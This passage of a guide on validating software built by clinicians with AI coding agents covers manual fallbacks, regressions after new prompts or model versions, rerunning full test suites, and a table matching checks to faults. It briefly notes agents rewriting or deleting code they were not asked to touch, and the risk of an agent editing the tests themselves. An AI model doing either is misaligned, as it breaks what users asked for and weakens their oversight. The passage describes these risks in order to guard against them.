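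A named owner reviews the results of these checks and the users' complaints, and a deputy covers absences. Staff also need a manual fallback that they still know how to use, such as the laboratory's own eGFR or a paper form for appointments. If the software stores records, the fallback has to include a recent copy of the data. Otherwise, if the seed inventory failed and staff went back to the old system, it would lack every batch entered since the switch.

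Someone on duty must be able to turn the program off without waiting for the person who built it. This is easy for a web page with one address but harder for a program installed on several computers, where copies may keep running after the team has withdrawn the new version.

### Every change is a new version

While the physicist was building the seed inventory, new features sometimes caused regressions, breaking something that had worked. The agent usually fixed these regressions after one report. In rare cases, the physicist went back to an earlier saved version and tried a different prompt. Manual testing revealed these regressions, but without automated tests it is hard to know whether there were others.

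A new prompt can cause a regression because the agent may rewrite code the user didn't ask it to change. Zietsman warns that an agent asked to tidy a program may remove a check for an unusual case because it looks like clutter. Similarly, if a colleague corrects the decay equation for palladium and the agent applies the new half-life to every seed, a test of palladium alone will still pass.

A new model version affects ordinary code that is already running only when the code is next edited, because the new model may fill gaps in the request differently from the model that wrote the code. Changing the model that reviews the code can also change which bugs are caught. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed up to 8.9% that the older model had caught. If the program itself sends text to a language model, as the practice's appointment summaries did,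 its behaviour can change as soon as that model changes, even if nobody edits the code.

The whole test suite therefore has to run again after every change, not just the tests for the part someone meant to change. FDA's finding that most software recalls came from later changes supports the same rule. This is practical only if the tests are automatic. If checking all eight requirements of the seed inventory by hand took half an hour, doing so after half of the 115 prompts would have taken nearly 29 hours, more than twice the time it took to build the inventory.

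The agent shouldn't be able to edit the master copy of the tests. A reviewer should read what changed, compare the component list with the previous one, and repeat the two-account trial if the change involves logins or records. Asking the agent for production-ready code lowers the risk of a security fault but doesn't replace these checks. If a calculation has changed, the new version should run alongside the old one for a time before staff rely on it.

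The table compares the checks on eight faults. "Maybe" means the result depends on the reviewer, the tool or the cases the team happens to try.

| Fault | Calculation tests | Code review | Static analysis | Component list | Two-account trial | Parallel run and pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant for men in the kidney equation | Yes | Maybe | No | No | No | Yes |
| Men's constant used for women, only in µmol/L | Maybe | Maybe | No | No | No | Maybe |
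| Search box that allows database injection | No | Maybe | Usually | No | No | Maybe |
| One patient can open another's record | No | Maybe | Rarely | No | Yes, on the pages tried | No |
| Harmful package under an invented name | No | Maybe | No | Usually | No | No |
| No warning when the data file won't open | No | Maybe | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Unit disappears on a small screen | No | Maybe | No | No | No | Yes |
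| Maximum dose lost after a new prompt | Yes, if rerun | Maybe | No | No | No | Maybe |
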